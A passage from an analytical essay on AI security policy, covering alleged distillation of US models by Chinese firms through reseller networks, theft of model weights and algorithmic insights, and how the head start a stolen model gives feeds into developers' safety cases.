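The agencies say that the six companies together extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is central to how the companies develop models. The agencies also describe a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that helps the companies get round bans on Chinese customers and hide where requests come from. They say distillation lets the companies spend less and finish their models much sooner.

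The agencies' account includes no reply from any of the six, and some of its dates don't fit. It says that DeepSeek drew on a list of US models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The claim about Kimi K3 is possible, but Moonshot released that model only about five weeks after Fable 5 came out, so Fable 5's answers could have influenced only the last stages of its training.

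If the agencies are broadly right, a rival can get much of a model's everyday ability for the price of subscriptions, which makes stealing the weights less attractive. But distillation can only draw on what the developer's service outputs. Fable 5's classifiers pass dangerous requests about hacking to a weaker model, so customers cannot collect Fable 5's best answers on that subject. Kimi K3's weak results in hacking fit the allegations, as The Decoder suggests, but the link is uncertain because GLM-5.3 did much better only a month later, and the agencies accuse its developer of distillation too.

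Someone with stolen weights could distil the model far more thoroughly than a customer could. The agencies advise US companies to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts receive. A thief could run a private copy without the classifiers, get unaltered answers in any quantity, and read all of the model's reasoning. A thief therefore gains most when the developer withholds something from its customers.

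### Stealing the method instead of the model

A thief might also go after the developer's research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to "algorithmic insights", which are new techniques and design know-how that substantially improve AI systems. Stolen insights don't include a model the thief can use at once, as stolen weights do, but they can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

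One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the idea before its publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a thief who obtained everything a leading developer had learned in a year could match its results with roughly a third of the computing power the thief would otherwise need. This would be especially valuable to a country that has good engineers but too few advanced chips.

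Insights are also harder to protect than weights. A limit on outgoing data can delay the theft of a two-terabyte file, but an important idea may fit into a few sentences that somebody overhears. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues listed 44 ways to steal insights and consulted 20 experts, who thought that attacks exploiting people and careless procedures were highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states. A developer could therefore defend its weights well and still lose much of its lead.

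A thief who takes the weights can also learn some of the methods, because a skilled engineer can examine the model and work out part of how the developer built it.

Most insights are useful only to someone with the computing power, data and staff to apply them. An extremist could not use a new way of training frontier models, except perhaps by selling it to someone better equipped. But cheap techniques for improving a finished model could help a small team get more out of one that is free to download. Some insights lose their value within weeks, once other researchers discover them independently.

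Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not try to measure the damage from particular thefts, so their view that some insights are worth more than any single model is a judgement. Such damage is hard to measure because it is difficult to tell how much of a rival's progress came from its own ideas, from borrowed ones or from another model's answers. They give the example of DeepSeek, crediting better methods, including distillation, with part of its success in matching US models using far less computing. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the company's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of data acquired through distillation.

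A safety case about a single model will usually not cover this danger, because the stolen method causes harm through models that someone else trains and the developer cannot test.

### Whether the ability would spread anyway

If free models catch up within months, a developer can argue that theft adds little, because the thief gets only a head start. OpenAI made a similar argument for publishing gpt-oss.

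The length of the head start is roughly

extra time = lag after release + time from theft to release − time the thief needs to get started

If the thief needs one month to get started, a model stolen on its release date gives a head start of two months in general abilities, where the lag is three months, and five and a half months in hacking, where the lag is six and a half. Stealing the model six months before its release increases the head start in hacking to eleven and a half months.

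The argument works well for an ageing model whose abilities are already on public sale, but is much weaker for a restricted or unreleased one. It is uncertain whether the argument holds for biology, because the measurements in the table cover general ability and hacking, not help with biological weapons. If developers of open models filter dangerous biology out of their training data, an open model with the stolen model's knowledge may take much longer to appear, or may never appear.

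A short head start can also do a lot of harm. Defenders are least prepared in the first months, and a theft uses up part of the adaptation buffer that Toner describes. A state trying to automate AI research could use a few months with the best model to help build the next one sooner, so its advantage might last after the stolen model is out of date.

The lag is also a forecast, and developers of open models can change their release plans. Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks and might hold back a more dangerous model for longer. According to Mozilla, Washington recently debated banning open models and decided against it. A ban could lengthen the lag, which would make a safety case that assumed three months too optimistic.

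A leading developer also influences how fast its models' abilities spread. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on answers from Fable 5, Kimi K3's abilities are partly a result of Anthropic's own release. Anthropic could not then simply include them in the baseline for its next safety case as abilities the world would have had anyway.

Even when theft adds little, the total risk may be too high. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each. Anyone can download that model. A stolen model might add little to what attackers can already do, but that would be because Firefox users are already so exposed.

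Suppose society can accept a 0.3% yearly risk of some catastrophe, freely available models already create a 0.4% risk, and theft of a new model would add 0.05 percentage points. The developer can truthfully call its contribution small, even though the total is already above the limit. If ten developers reason the same way and their contributions simply add up, the total rises to 0.9%.
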